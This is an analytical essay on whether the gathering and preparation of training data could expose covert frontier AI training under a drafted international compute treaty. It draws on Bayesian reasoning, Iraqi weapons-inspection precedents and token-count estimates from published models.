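# Training data as evidence of covert frontier AI training

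## Covert training and the argument from data

Covert training is the secret development of an AI model in breach of an agreement that forbids it or requires the developer to declare it. No international agreement of that kind is in force, but researchers have drafted one in full. Research on verifying such an agreement has concentrated on computer chips, because a large training run needs thousands of them and they are expensive, traceable and give off a lot of heat. A run also needs trillions of words of text as training data, which must be gathered, cleaned and put in order before the chips can start. That work can involve websites, sellers and contractors who have no loyalty to the project. Researchers have paid much less attention to whether it could expose a hidden run. Such evidence would matter most when inspectors already know where the chips are and the owner says they are being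 used for something harmless.

### Tokens, training and FLOP

A language model reads text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word may be several. Pretraining is the first stage of learning and by far the largest by volume of text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of internal numbers that determine its behavior) to make that token slightly more probable. After trillions of such corrections, the model can continue almost any text. It has also learned much about the subjects of the text, because predicting the next line of a physics textbook well requires some grasp of physics.

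Post-training makes the pretrained model useful. Developers show it examples of good answers, train it on people's ratings of its replies, and have it learn by trial and error on automatically scored tasks (reinforcement learning). This stage uses much less text than pretraining, but people or other models have to write a larger share of it specifically for training.

Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations performed. In pretraining, that total grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so a bigger run normally uses more text. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of that year at about 10²⁵ FLOP. Running a finished model to answer users, called inference, also takes computation but requires no training text.

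### From raw source to corpus

Developers prepare the training data, called the corpus, in five steps. They first collect raw material. Much of it comes from crawlers, which are programs that fetch web pages in bulk, while books, scientific papers, computer code and transcripts are downloaded, licensed or bought. Developers then extract the text, because web pages also contain menus and advertising, and scanned books are only images until software recognizes the letters. Next, they filter out spam, unwanted languages, illegal material and poor-quality pages, often using small models that score each document. They also remove duplicates, since the same news story may appear thousands of times and a model trained on the same passage too often memorizes it. Finally, they choose the proportions of code, mathematics, fiction and other material, commonly after training small trial models on different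 mixes.

Outsiders see very little of how training data is prepared. Collection involves outside parties, because the collector sends requests to other people's servers, signs contracts and pays invoices. Extraction, filtering, deduplication and mixing take place on the operator's own machines, largely on ordinary server processors, and an outsider would learn of them mainly from the staff. Post-training data is more exposed, since people have to write the examples and rate the answers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that such paid work was already an industry of about $5 billion in 2023, much of it in lower-wage countries.

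### The agreement and the covert run

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. It is meant to stop anyone from building AI so superior to humans that it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would check compliance. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will is lacking.

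The draft treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must be reported in advance and approved in writing by on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs are unrestricted. Models from before the treaty may receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training. The upper limit is about a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the drafters give for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the front of the field in 2025, so a frontier run would far exceed it.

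The rules on chips are meant to make those limits enforceable. Any cluster of AI chips with more capacity than sixteen H100s (Nvidia data-center chips; sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025) has to be kept in a declared facility. Governments submit a register of these clusters within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force and update it at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues chose sixteen partly because a hidden cluster of that size would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Owners may keep running existing models in declared facilities, so inspectors have to distinguish this permitted inference from forbidden training. They could use cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work. They could also slow the links between chips, since training with 2025 methods needs much faster links than inference does. If these measures don't give enough assurance, the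 owner has to switch the chips off.

A covert run could take place inside such a facility. The operator could register the data center and declare, as cover, that it serves an existing chatbot, runs weather simulations, or trains driving software under one of the draft's exemptions, while some of the same chips train a forbidden model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026), a later paper by one of the treaty's four drafters, explains why a violator might take the risk: large-scale training needs large clusters, which are likely to be known, while secret sites are likely to be small. The diversion could also be short. On the treaty drafters' figures, 10,000 H100-equivalents pass the 10²⁴ limit in 1.2 days and 100,000 pass it in under three hours. At that rate, the larger cluster would finish a run a hundred times the limit in about twelve days.

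Under this scheme, inspectors see training data mainly when operators declare their runs honestly. Anyone who reports a run above 10²² FLOP must give inspectors supervised access to all the training data. An operator who hides a run gives them nothing, and the proposals for catching such operators rely on other evidence. Scher and colleagues list eleven ways to find undeclared chips, including sales records, satellite pictures and sting operations, but none involves watching for the collection of text. None of the ten verification methods that Wasil and colleagues describe does either, and their section on financial intelligence deals with purchases of hardware. Scher and colleagues do propose reviews of training data, but for chips that inspectors already monitor.

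The draft's whistleblower protections could cover people who work with data. They extend to contractors and suppliers as well as employees, void their confidentiality agreements, and promise them and their families asylum. A firm that sold text to the project, or a contractor who rated answers for it, would seem to qualify. Credible information from such a source could prompt a challenge inspection, for which the host state must open the site within 24 hours. But the coalition's Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own soil. No party has to accept more than twenty inspections a year. Evidence from data would have to persuade a reluctant council or else help the two countries' intelligence services, which the draft leaves free to investigate independently.

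### Five premises

No published study appears to make the case from data as a single argument, so the version below is a reconstruction. In it, a trace means a sign of data work that someone outside the project can observe.

1. A frontier run needs trillions of prepared tokens.
2. Gathering those tokens leaves traces outside the project.
3. The traces fit training better than they fit the cover story.
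4. The people who do the work know its purpose or can infer it.
5. The project cannot live on data that it already holds.

If all five hold, a covert run will probably come to light through its data even when the chips look innocent.

There are two ways to reach that conclusion. The first relies on traces (premises 2 and 3). For example, a website owner might notice a flood of automated requests, or a publisher might sell an archive to a buyer who claims to forecast the weather and has no evident use for it. The strength of this evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the trace is if there is a covert run than if the cover story is true. The second relies on witnesses (premise 4) and can work even when the traces are worthless as evidence, since a single contractor who understands the job can report it however ordinary the invoices look. Both need premises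 1 and 5, because a project with no new data to gather produces no new traces and recruits few new witnesses.

The four premises on the route through traces also have to all be true at once. If each has an 80 percent chance of being true in a given case, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true is about 41 percent. The conclusion can therefore be weakly supported even when each premise is likely to be true, which is a good reason to examine the premises one at a time.

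The argument is attractive partly because data work has to come before training. Wasil and colleagues want verification to give early and reliable warnings. Inspectors who measure power or network traffic can catch a run only while it is under way, and on the figures above a run may last only days. A trace of data work could reach the verification authority, the body that checks whether parties keep the agreement, before any forbidden training has begun. Most such traces would also arise far from the chips, so they would be some evidence of a secret site too, although the authority would have no declared activity there to compare them with.

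Reliability is more doubtful, partly for a legal reason. Merely having an unregistered cluster of seventeen H100s violates the draft treaty, so an inspector who finds one has proved a violation. No article forbids collecting or keeping text, so an inspector who finds ten trillion clean tokens on a disk still has to show what they were for. Research into better ways of curating data, however, might fall under the treaty's separate ban on research.

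### Data as an object of control

Most specialists who have compared the inputs to AI would expect little from data. Sastry and colleagues, a group drawn from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, rate each input on four properties that make it easier to govern. Their ratings for computing power, data and skilled people are these:

| Property | Computing power | Data | Skilled people |
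|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Medium |
| Excludability (can others keep someone from using it?) | High | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Low |
| Concentration of the supply chain | High | Low | Medium |

One company makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and while someone is using a chip, no one else can. Data, by contrast, is intangible. Anyone can copy a published file at almost no cost without removing the original, and can share the copy without limit, even after the publisher takes the original down. Scher, writing about intelligence work, reaches a similar view, calling data centers and chips "the only input with a notable physical footprint" in AI research.

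A rough calculation supports the point more strongly than either paper does. A token of English takes up about four bytes, so ten trillion tokens of plain text come to about 40 terabytes, which fits on two or three large hard drives. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. An operator who copies or steals a finished corpus can carry the result of all that collecting and filtering in a bag, without leaving visits in website logs or bills from suppliers.

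Part of this objection does not apply to the argument from data. Sastry and colleagues ask mainly what a government could withhold, and they write mostly about how hard it is to keep data from people once it is public. A state that cannot stop a company from copying the web may still be able to notice the copying. Server logs, contracts and recollections can also be evidence, even though they have no physical footprint for a satellite or an inspector at the gate to see. Scher himself expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering to be the most effective means against covert projects. The table is consistent with this, since it rates people as easier to detect than data, but that rating is for AI talent in general and may not apply to those who clean text or rate answers for a living.

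The objection still applies in full to premise 5. All the arguments for data as evidence concern the making of a corpus, and an operator who already has one does not need to make it. The draft treaty caps further training on models that predate it and requires a register of chips within 120 days, but it does not require anyone to declare the text they held when it came into force.

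## When a trace contradicts a cover story

Premise 3 of the argument, that the traces fit training better than they fit the cover story, is a matter of degree. Nearly every trace of data work has some innocent explanation, so inspectors need to know how good that explanation is. A trace is hard to explain innocently when its likelihood ratio is high, meaning that the trace is much more probable if training took place than if the cover story is true.

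### Working out the ratio

Suppose the verification authority estimates a 2 percent chance of a covert run at a facility before it looks at any data work. Suppose also that a certain trace appears in 30 percent of covert runs and 1 percent of innocent cases, so its likelihood ratio is 30. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Among 10,000 such facilities, 200 would hide a covert run, and 60 of those would show the trace. Of the other 9,800, 98 would show it too. Of the 158 facilities with the trace, 60 would be hiding a run, so the chance of a covert run at any one of them is about 38 percent. The trace is thirty times as common at facilities that hide a run, but a facility that shows it is still more likely not to be hiding one, because so few facilities do.

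If the authority looks for the trace and does not find it, much less changes. The trace is missing at 140 guilty facilities and 9,702 innocent ones, which puts the chance of a covert run at about 1.4 percent, down from 2. Searching can clear an operator only if covert runs almost always leave the trace. If 90 percent of them did, a failed search would bring the chance down to 0.2 percent. (An operator who already holds the data is less likely to leave the trace, which weakens the evidence in both directions.)

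Odds make the sum shorter:

odds after the trace = odds before the trace × likelihood ratio

A chance of 2 percent is odds of 1 to 49. Multiplying by 30 gives 30 to 49, which is 38 percent again. The same rule shows how much depends on the starting point:

| Chance of a covert run before the trace | After a trace with ratio 3 | Ratio 30 | Ratio 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.6% | 6% | 38% |
| 2% | 6% | 38% | 86% |
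| 20% | 43% | 88% | 99% |

Two governments could fully agree on the evidence and still disagree about whether to act on it, because one trusted the operator less to start with.

A covert run cannot leave a trace more than 100 percent of the time, so the ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the innocent frequency. If innocent operators leave a certain trace half the time, its ratio is at most 2, even if every covert run leaves it. The innocent frequency therefore deserves most of an inspector's attention. It is also easier to estimate, since the authority can study operators it has good reason to trust, while nobody has a collection of known covert runs to study. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on what AI verification can learn from arms control, proposes joint tests in which agencies, laboratories and chip makers find out what a monitoring system detects and what information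 it reveals. Its precedent is a group of scientists who spent two decades testing methods that later went into the nuclear test ban treaty.

Several traces together can be stronger evidence than one. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that inspectors will often have to combine verification tools because every tool is imperfect. In the example, a second trace with a ratio of 30 would raise the chance from 38 to about 95 percent. But multiplying the ratios this way is valid only if the traces have separate innocent causes. A company starting a search engine will both crawl the web and buy a lot of storage, so an inspector who has seen the crawling learns almost nothing from the storage.

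### Size and attribution

A small trace can be harder to explain than a large one. A search company may copy billions of pages a month, but the volume is no evidence against it, because search companies have to copy pages. Few weather centers would have any reason to pay for even five hundred worked solutions to algebra problems.

Identifying who left a trace is a separate problem from working out what the trace shows. A signed contract can show who bought an archive but not what the buyer wanted it for, while another trace may point strongly to training without showing whose training it is. Suppose inspectors watch fifty facilities like those in the example and see the trace once, but don't know which facility left it. The chance that the unknown source hides a run is still 38 percent. But any particular facility has only a one-in-fifty chance of being the source, so the chance that it hides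 a run rises only from 2 percent to about 2.2 percent, and the authority still can't tell which facility to inspect. Daley makes a similar distinction for computing power, treating the discovery of a hidden cluster and the tracing of a run spread across several firms or countries as separate tasks.

### Four cover stories

Daley notes that the same cluster can do permitted research, run commercial products and serve an intelligence agency. An operator can therefore choose among several cover stories, and four of them account for most of what a large cluster of AI chips might plausibly be doing. There appears to be no survey of the data work each activity involves, so the descriptions here are inferred from how the activities work.

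The first cover story is that the operator's chips are answering users' questions with a model trained before the agreement. Most of the text involved would then be users' questions and the model's answers. The service may also fetch web pages while composing an answer, license news articles to quote, and pay people to check replies for errors or abuse. The draft treaty lets the operator update an old model within a cap, so buying some new training examples is normal too, but a newly cleaned corpus of trillions of tokens is not.

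The second cover story is scientific computing, in which the chips simulate weather, materials or proteins. The data can be enormous, but it consists mainly of measurements and the output of earlier simulations. Some laboratories search journal articles for results, so buying a scientific archive may be innocent. Novels, chat transcripts and people hired to rate conversational answers would be much harder to explain.

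The third cover story, training small permitted models, involves the same data work as a frontier run. It usually takes less data, but not always, because a developer can stay under a FLOP limit while training a small model on a great deal of text. Inspectors see the training data of all reported runs, so they can ask about any text the operator has gathered that appears in none of them.

The last cover story is web search or archiving. A search company crawls the web, extracts the text, removes spam and near-duplicates, and scores pages for quality, which is most of the work of preparing a training corpus. It may also pay people to judge its results. Traces of collection therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1 against this story. The story does not explain paying people to write model answers, however. Inspectors can also check whether a supposed search engine has users or a supposed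 archive keeps the original pages, and if not, that is evidence against the story.

A crawl of the whole web might thus be no evidence of covert training if the operator claims to run a search engine, but strong evidence if it claims to forecast the weather. This difference helps inspectors only if the operator has to explain its business before the trace is found. If it can add a search engine to its account afterward, the crawl is no longer strong evidence. An agreement that relied on this kind of evidence would need operators to declare the data work they expect to do, along with how they use their chips.

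### Growth medium in Iraq

Inspectors have drawn similar inferences before, from goods rather than text. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, and the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) went in to check. Iraq maintained that it had done only basic military research in biology, with a staff of ten. Some of the strongest evidence against this was growth medium, the nutrient mixture on which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use it to identify infections, but a weapons plant can use it to grow anthrax.

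The United Nations (1995) described the mismatch in an April report. In 1988, an Iraqi import agency bought nearly 39,000 kilograms of growth medium, which Iraq said was for hospital laboratories. By Iraq's own figures, all its hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate, the purchase would have lasted almost two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five years.

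Iraq called this a one-time mistake, but the packaging and contents of the order didn't fit that explanation either. Hospitals buy medium in packs of a kilogram or less because it spoils quickly once opened, but these shipments came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The order left out the types that hospitals use most and consisted of a few that suit anthrax and botulinum, both of which Iraq admitted having studied. Meanwhile, the health ministry kept buying its usual small amounts through its own import division. Inspectors also found evidence of more bulk purchases in 1989 and 1990.

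About 17 tons of growth medium were missing. Iraq said it had sent them to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed both the medium and the paperwork after the war. But it had sent none to regions without riots, and it had not restocked the hospitals that lost theirs, although it still had tons of good medium in storage. Iraq produced documents to support its story, but later admitted that it had "recreated" them.

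The inspectors concluded that there was a high risk that Iraq had used some of the medium to make biological agents. They were right. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), Iraq acknowledged an offensive program on 1 July 1995 but still denied that it had made weapons. On 17 August, ten days after a general who had overseen the secret programs left for Jordan, it also admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. The medium was good evidence that Iraq had produced the agents, but it could not show whether Iraq had put them into weapons.

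The inference was also slow. According to *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists chronology drawn from UN reports, the attempt to compare the growth medium acquired with the medium accounted for began in autumn 1994, six years after the main purchase. Such a delay would matter more with AI. Daley writes that if monitors detect a run only after the operator has trained and copied the model, they have information but no warning.

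### Aluminum tubes

Iraq's later attempts to buy aluminum tubes looked like the same kind of evidence. Iraq sought more than 100,000 high-strength tubes, and in June 2001 a seizure in Jordan stopped part of a shipment. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a fast-turning tube, and the tubes Iraq wanted were subject to nuclear export controls. Albright (2003) recounts that President George W. Bush and senior officials widely described them as key centrifuge parts and as proof that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program.

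Iraq said it wanted the tubes for rockets. Experts at the US Department of Energy also thought a conventional military use more plausible. The tubes closely resembled the casings of an 81-millimeter rocket that Iraq had made for years, and in 1996 Iraq had declared a stock of more than 65,000 tubes of the same alloy. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for banned weapons, agreed. It found no program to design a centrifuge around a tube of that size, and the former head of Iraq's centrifuge work told its interviewers that nobody in the country could have managed the redesign.

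Much of the suspicion had come from the precision of the tubes, which seemed excessive for a cheap and inaccurate rocket. The Iraq Survey Group traced that precision to a committee that met in 2000 to make the rocket more accurate. The committee let the mass of the rocket's body vary by only 30 grams, where older drawings had allowed 100 or 150. A production engineer then demanded walls twice as even as the rocket reportedly needed, so that the finished tubes would pass military inspection. The special shipping instructions also had an ordinary explanation, because tubes bought from Germany in the 1980s had corroded in outdoor storage and the official in charge of military industry was upset to see them.

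Some inconsistencies remained. Iraq had made earlier rockets from tubes below the new standard, and in the last months before the war it accepted cruder tubes that it had made itself. The Iraq Survey Group attributed the continued search for better tubes abroad partly to bureaucratic momentum, and judged the inconsistencies too weak to show a nuclear purpose.

### Why one inference held and the other failed

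The order for tubes was large and its buyer was known, but neither fact was much help. A country that already makes a rocket of this diameter will probably reorder the tubes at some point, whether or not it also wants a bomb. If the probability of an innocent reorder was even one half, the likelihood ratio was at most 2, and the order could not have raised a 2 percent suspicion above 4 percent. The tubes' extra precision seemed to raise the ratio only because analysts asked how much precision a sensible engineer would need for a rocket, when they should have asked how often Iraq's rocket makers would ask for more than they needed. The inspectors who studied the growth medium could answer the corresponding question directly, because Iraq had declared how much its hospitals used and the health ministry's ordinary orders showed what a normal purchase looked like.

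The medium was also ready to use for the forbidden purpose, whereas the tubes would have needed shortening and machining inside and out, which was inconsistent with Iraq's insistence on fine tolerances. The British government's dossier of September 2002 mentioned the tubes' possible use in centrifuges but left out this work, which made the evidence look stronger than it was.

Other traces supported the first inference but not the second. Iraq had bought a dryer that could turn bacterial slurry into particles of the best size for a weapon. It had also built a large plant at Al Hakam, supposedly for animal feed, with costly air filters that animal feed does not require. The United Nations (2005) later dated the construction to March through December of 1988, the year of the large purchase of growth medium. A working centrifuge program would have needed bearings, motors and design drawings.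 After the war, searchers found none for a centrifuge of this size, which was strong evidence against such a program.

Iraq's secrecy about buying the aluminum tubes was poor evidence of their purpose, because sanctions gave it reason to hide the purchase whatever the tubes were for. An AI company might likewise hide a purchase of text because it fears a copyright suit or doesn't want rivals to learn its plans.

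The growth-medium reasoning only partly applies to text. Wasil and colleagues apply it to hardware, suggesting that a surge of chip imports far beyond the known needs of a region's declared facilities would indicate a breach. That works because a facility can use only so many chips. Hospitals use up medium, and what they don't use spoils, so a two-century supply makes no sense. Text does not run out or go bad, and storing it costs little, so a company may reasonably keep far more than it currently uses. Inspectors also can't compare totals and find 17 tons missing, since copying a file leaves the original in place. With text, they would have to rely more on what the material is and how someone has prepared it, the equivalents of the choice of medium and the drums.

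### The cost of a false alarm

In the worked example, 98 of the 158 facilities that show the trace are innocent. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the authority does next. Acting on a 38 percent chance of a covert run makes sense if missing one would be more than about 1.6 times as harmful as acting against an innocent operator. Asking the operator for an explanation easily meets that condition, but a public accusation or sanctions might not.

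False alarms also use up inspections. In a country with 1,000 declared facilities, 20 of them guilty, the trace would flag six guilty facilities and about ten innocent ones. Inspecting them all would use up most of the country's yearly quota of twenty challenge inspections. If the authority watched for four unrelated traces, each found at 1 percent of innocent facilities, about 39 innocent facilities would show at least one. Watching for more kinds of trace catches more covert runs, but it also adds false alarms unless the authority waits for two or more traces to appear together.

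Each inspection also carries risks for the inspected side. An inspector who comes to check a single claim may learn how a laboratory organizes its work, or which sites serve the military. Daley describes a loop that can follow, in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, less access leaves more doubt, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand still more intrusive checks. The harm was far greater in the case of the tubes, where the mistaken claim became part of the public argument for invading Iraq.

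Technical work can estimate how often false alarms will occur, but governments have to decide how many they will accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides needed inspections to settle doubtful cases. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Each figure was a political judgment about how much doubt a government could accept, and as Daley points out, neither came from a seismologist. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

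## How much data a frontier run needs

Premise 1 is that a frontier run needs trillions of prepared tokens. It is the easiest of the five premises to check, because developers of open models publish their token counts. The exact number also matters, because a project that needs ten trillion tokens can download them ready-made, while one that needs seventy trillion probably has to gather some itself and may leave traces in doing so.

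### From computation to tokens

When a model processes a token in training, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more operations per parameter, which makes six in all. The size of a run is therefore roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The formula alone does not settle how much text a run needs, since a developer can spend the same computation on a large model and little text or on a small model and a lot of text.

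In 2022, DeepMind researchers trained several hundred models to find the best way to split a given amount of computation between model size and training data. They concluded that about 20 tokens per parameter works best. People call this the Chinchilla rule, after a model the researchers built to test it, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

If D is 20N, the formula becomes C ≈ 120N², so the number of parameters, N, is the square root of C/120. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, that gives about 913 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens.

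| Size of run | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (the draft treaty's limit) | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 913 billion | 18 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.0 trillion | 41 trillion |
| 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.5 trillion | 71 trillion |

A 10²⁶ run might take twelve days on a large declared cluster. An operator who diverted the cluster for that long would need all, or nearly all, of the 18 trillion tokens ready at the start.

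The number of training tokens grows with the square root of computation, so a run that uses a hundred times as much computation needs only ten times as much text. The amount of data is therefore a poor guide to how serious a breach is. Electricity use would show the difference much more clearly.

### What developers report using

Most large open models are now sparse, meaning that they use only a small part of the network for each token. Designers divide much of the network into parts called experts, and the model selects a few of them for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion per token. The computation needed for training depends on these active parameters, so N in the formula is 49 billion. DeepSeek trained the model on 33 trillion tokens, which works out to about 9.7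 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With the same amount of computation, a developer following the Chinchilla rule would have used only 5.7 trillion tokens.

Other developers have made similar choices. Three 2026 reports give token counts for their models: *GLM-5*, from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University; *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, from Nvidia; and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, from the American company Arcee AI. The last two columns of this table show the results of applying the formulas above to each model's active parameters.

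| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens used | Estimated FLOP | Tokens by the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 5.7 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.9 trillion |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.8 trillion |
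| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.7 trillion |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 trillion |

All five runs exceed the draft treaty's limit, and their developers used four to eleven times as many tokens as the rule gives. A likely reason is that sparse models use little compute per token, so developers can train on more text.

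Developers also exceed the rule when they care more about the cost of running a model than the cost of training it. A small model is cheap to run, and training it on more text improves it without making it bigger. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model of about 0.9 billion parameters, meant for devices with little memory and pretrained on 5 trillion tokens, which is more than 4,000 tokens per parameter. Arcee trained its smallest model, Trinity Nano, on 10 trillion tokens, though it has only a billion active parameters.

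Such models make training small permitted models a more plausible cover story. By the formula, training Trinity Nano took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, an amount the draft treaty would allow with approval. By the Chinchilla rule, the same 10 trillion tokens would be enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, thirty times the limit.

Corpora have also grown more slowly of late. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), a study that compares 23 models, gives about 1.8 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 2 of 2023 and 15.6 trillion for Llama 3 of 2024. DeepSeek's 33 trillion in 2026 is only about twice the Llama 3 figure. (Such comparisons are rough, because developers divide text into tokens differently. K2-Horizon's smallest model, for instance, has a smaller vocabulary than its larger siblings and so needs more tokens for the same passage.)

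### Repeated text and reinforcement learning

A token count records how much text a model trained on, including any text it saw more than once. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists how often the model's developers used each dataset. Their first training phase covered about 23 trillion "effective" tokens, counting repeats. They used one set of 190.6 billion tokens of mathematics examples twice, a small mathematics set four times, and most of the other datasets once.

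A developer who trained on a whole corpus twice would need to gather only half as much text. Published runs could have repeated much more of their data than they did. DeepSeek prepared a corpus of just over 32 trillion tokens and trained its larger model on 33 trillion, so it used almost all of the text only once. A model learns less from a passage with each repetition, but a covert developer worried about exposure might accept a somewhat worse model to collect less text.

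Reinforcement learning also reduces the need for text, because the model writes most of the text itself as it attempts its tasks. It leaves less computation for pretraining, and under the Chinchilla rule the size of the corpus is proportional to the square root of pretraining computation. If half of a 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP budget goes to reinforcement learning, the corpus falls from 71 trillion to 50 trillion tokens. If nine tenths does, it falls to about 22 trillion.

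### The stock of public text

The supply of text limits how far corpora can grow. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the stock of public text written by people at around 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, which published the paper, gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate counts only text good enough for training and is adjusted upward because models can usefully train on the same text more than once, so the amount of distinct good text is smaller.

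DeepSeek's corpus equals about 11 percent of the central estimate of the world's usable public text, and a 71-trillion-token corpus would equal about 24 percent. At the low end of the interval, the larger corpus would take up most of the stock. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued, or sooner if they trained models on more text than the most efficient amount. The open models of 2026 use far less than the full stock, and some of their training text was generated by other models. The developers of the strongest closed models don't publish token counts.

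How noticeable a covert project's data collection is depends partly on how much of the public text it needs. A project that needs a tenth of it can get most of that from the same places as everyone else, and would look much like any other collector. A project that needs most of it would have to search less obvious places, such as private archives, small-language websites and scanned books, where a bulk buyer or visitor is more noticeable. Judging by the published corpora, a covert project would usually need a small enough share to rely mostly on the common sources.

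### From web pages to tokens

A developer has to collect far more raw material than ends up in the corpus. For example, FineWeb, a public corpus of English web text that Penedo and colleagues released in 2024, contains about 15 trillion tokens drawn from 96 snapshots of the web made by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives web pages. A snapshot from spring 2024 held about 2.7 billion pages and roughly 400 terabytes of raw HTML.

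If that snapshot was typical, FineWeb kept about 156 billion tokens per snapshot, or 58 tokens per page fetched. At four bytes per token, that is about 0.6 terabytes out of 400, or less than one byte in 600. The rest was mostly page code, menus, foreign-language text, duplicates and writing that the filters rejected. A developer who wanted several languages would keep more. At these rates, each trillion tokens of finished text takes about 17 billion page fetches and 2,600 terabytes of HTML.

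Developers can also filter much more strictly. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes Ultra-FineWeb, which other researchers made by further filtering FineWeb and a Chinese counterpart. About a trillion English tokens remained, roughly a fifteenth of FineWeb's total. With filtering this strict, collecting a trillion tokens takes all 96 snapshots, or about 260 billion page fetches and nearly 40 petabytes of HTML.

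Web pages make up only part of a corpus. In pretraining Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia took about 49 percent of the first 15 trillion tokens and about 38 percent of the last 5 trillion from web crawls, or 46 percent overall. These figures include web text that models had rewritten. At that share, a 33-trillion-token corpus would contain about 15 trillion tokens of web text, as much as FineWeb. A covert project collecting that text from scratch at FineWeb's yield would need around 260 billion page fetches, or more than 8,000 a second for a year. A 71-trillion-token corpus would need more than twice as many.

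Almost all of this data exists only during collection. The finished 71-trillion-token corpus would take up about 280 terabytes, but anyone watching the collection could have seen tens of petabytes moving across the internet.

### What a covert project would need

All of these developers worked openly and could use as many chips as they could afford, but a covert project would have fewer. *AI 2040*, by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group offers it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a writer who helped with the scenario, the group estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, and it plans for the possibility that a rival is secretly training a dangerous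 model on the rest.

In one branch of the scenario, the group assumes that a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. That is a lot of chips to hide, but people have already moved as many in secret. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. (Smuggled chips are hidden from American export officials, though, and not necessarily from the Chinese government.)

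An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Developers rarely get more than part of that speed in practice, so suppose that the project gets 35 percent. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the total is

500,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 million ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

which is the last row of the first table. If the project spent it all on one pretraining run and followed the Chinchilla rule, it would need about 71 trillion tokens.

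The amount of data needed depends on how much computation each chip is assumed to perform. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that 27 million H100-equivalents could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. At that rate, 500,000 chips would perform about 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would require about 135 trillion tokens. The treaty drafters' figures give about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, between this and the 16-bit estimate. Part of the difference is probably due to lower-precision arithmetic, which chips perform faster. Nvidia pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra largely in a 4-bit format, so a covert project could plausibly exceed the 16-bit estimate.

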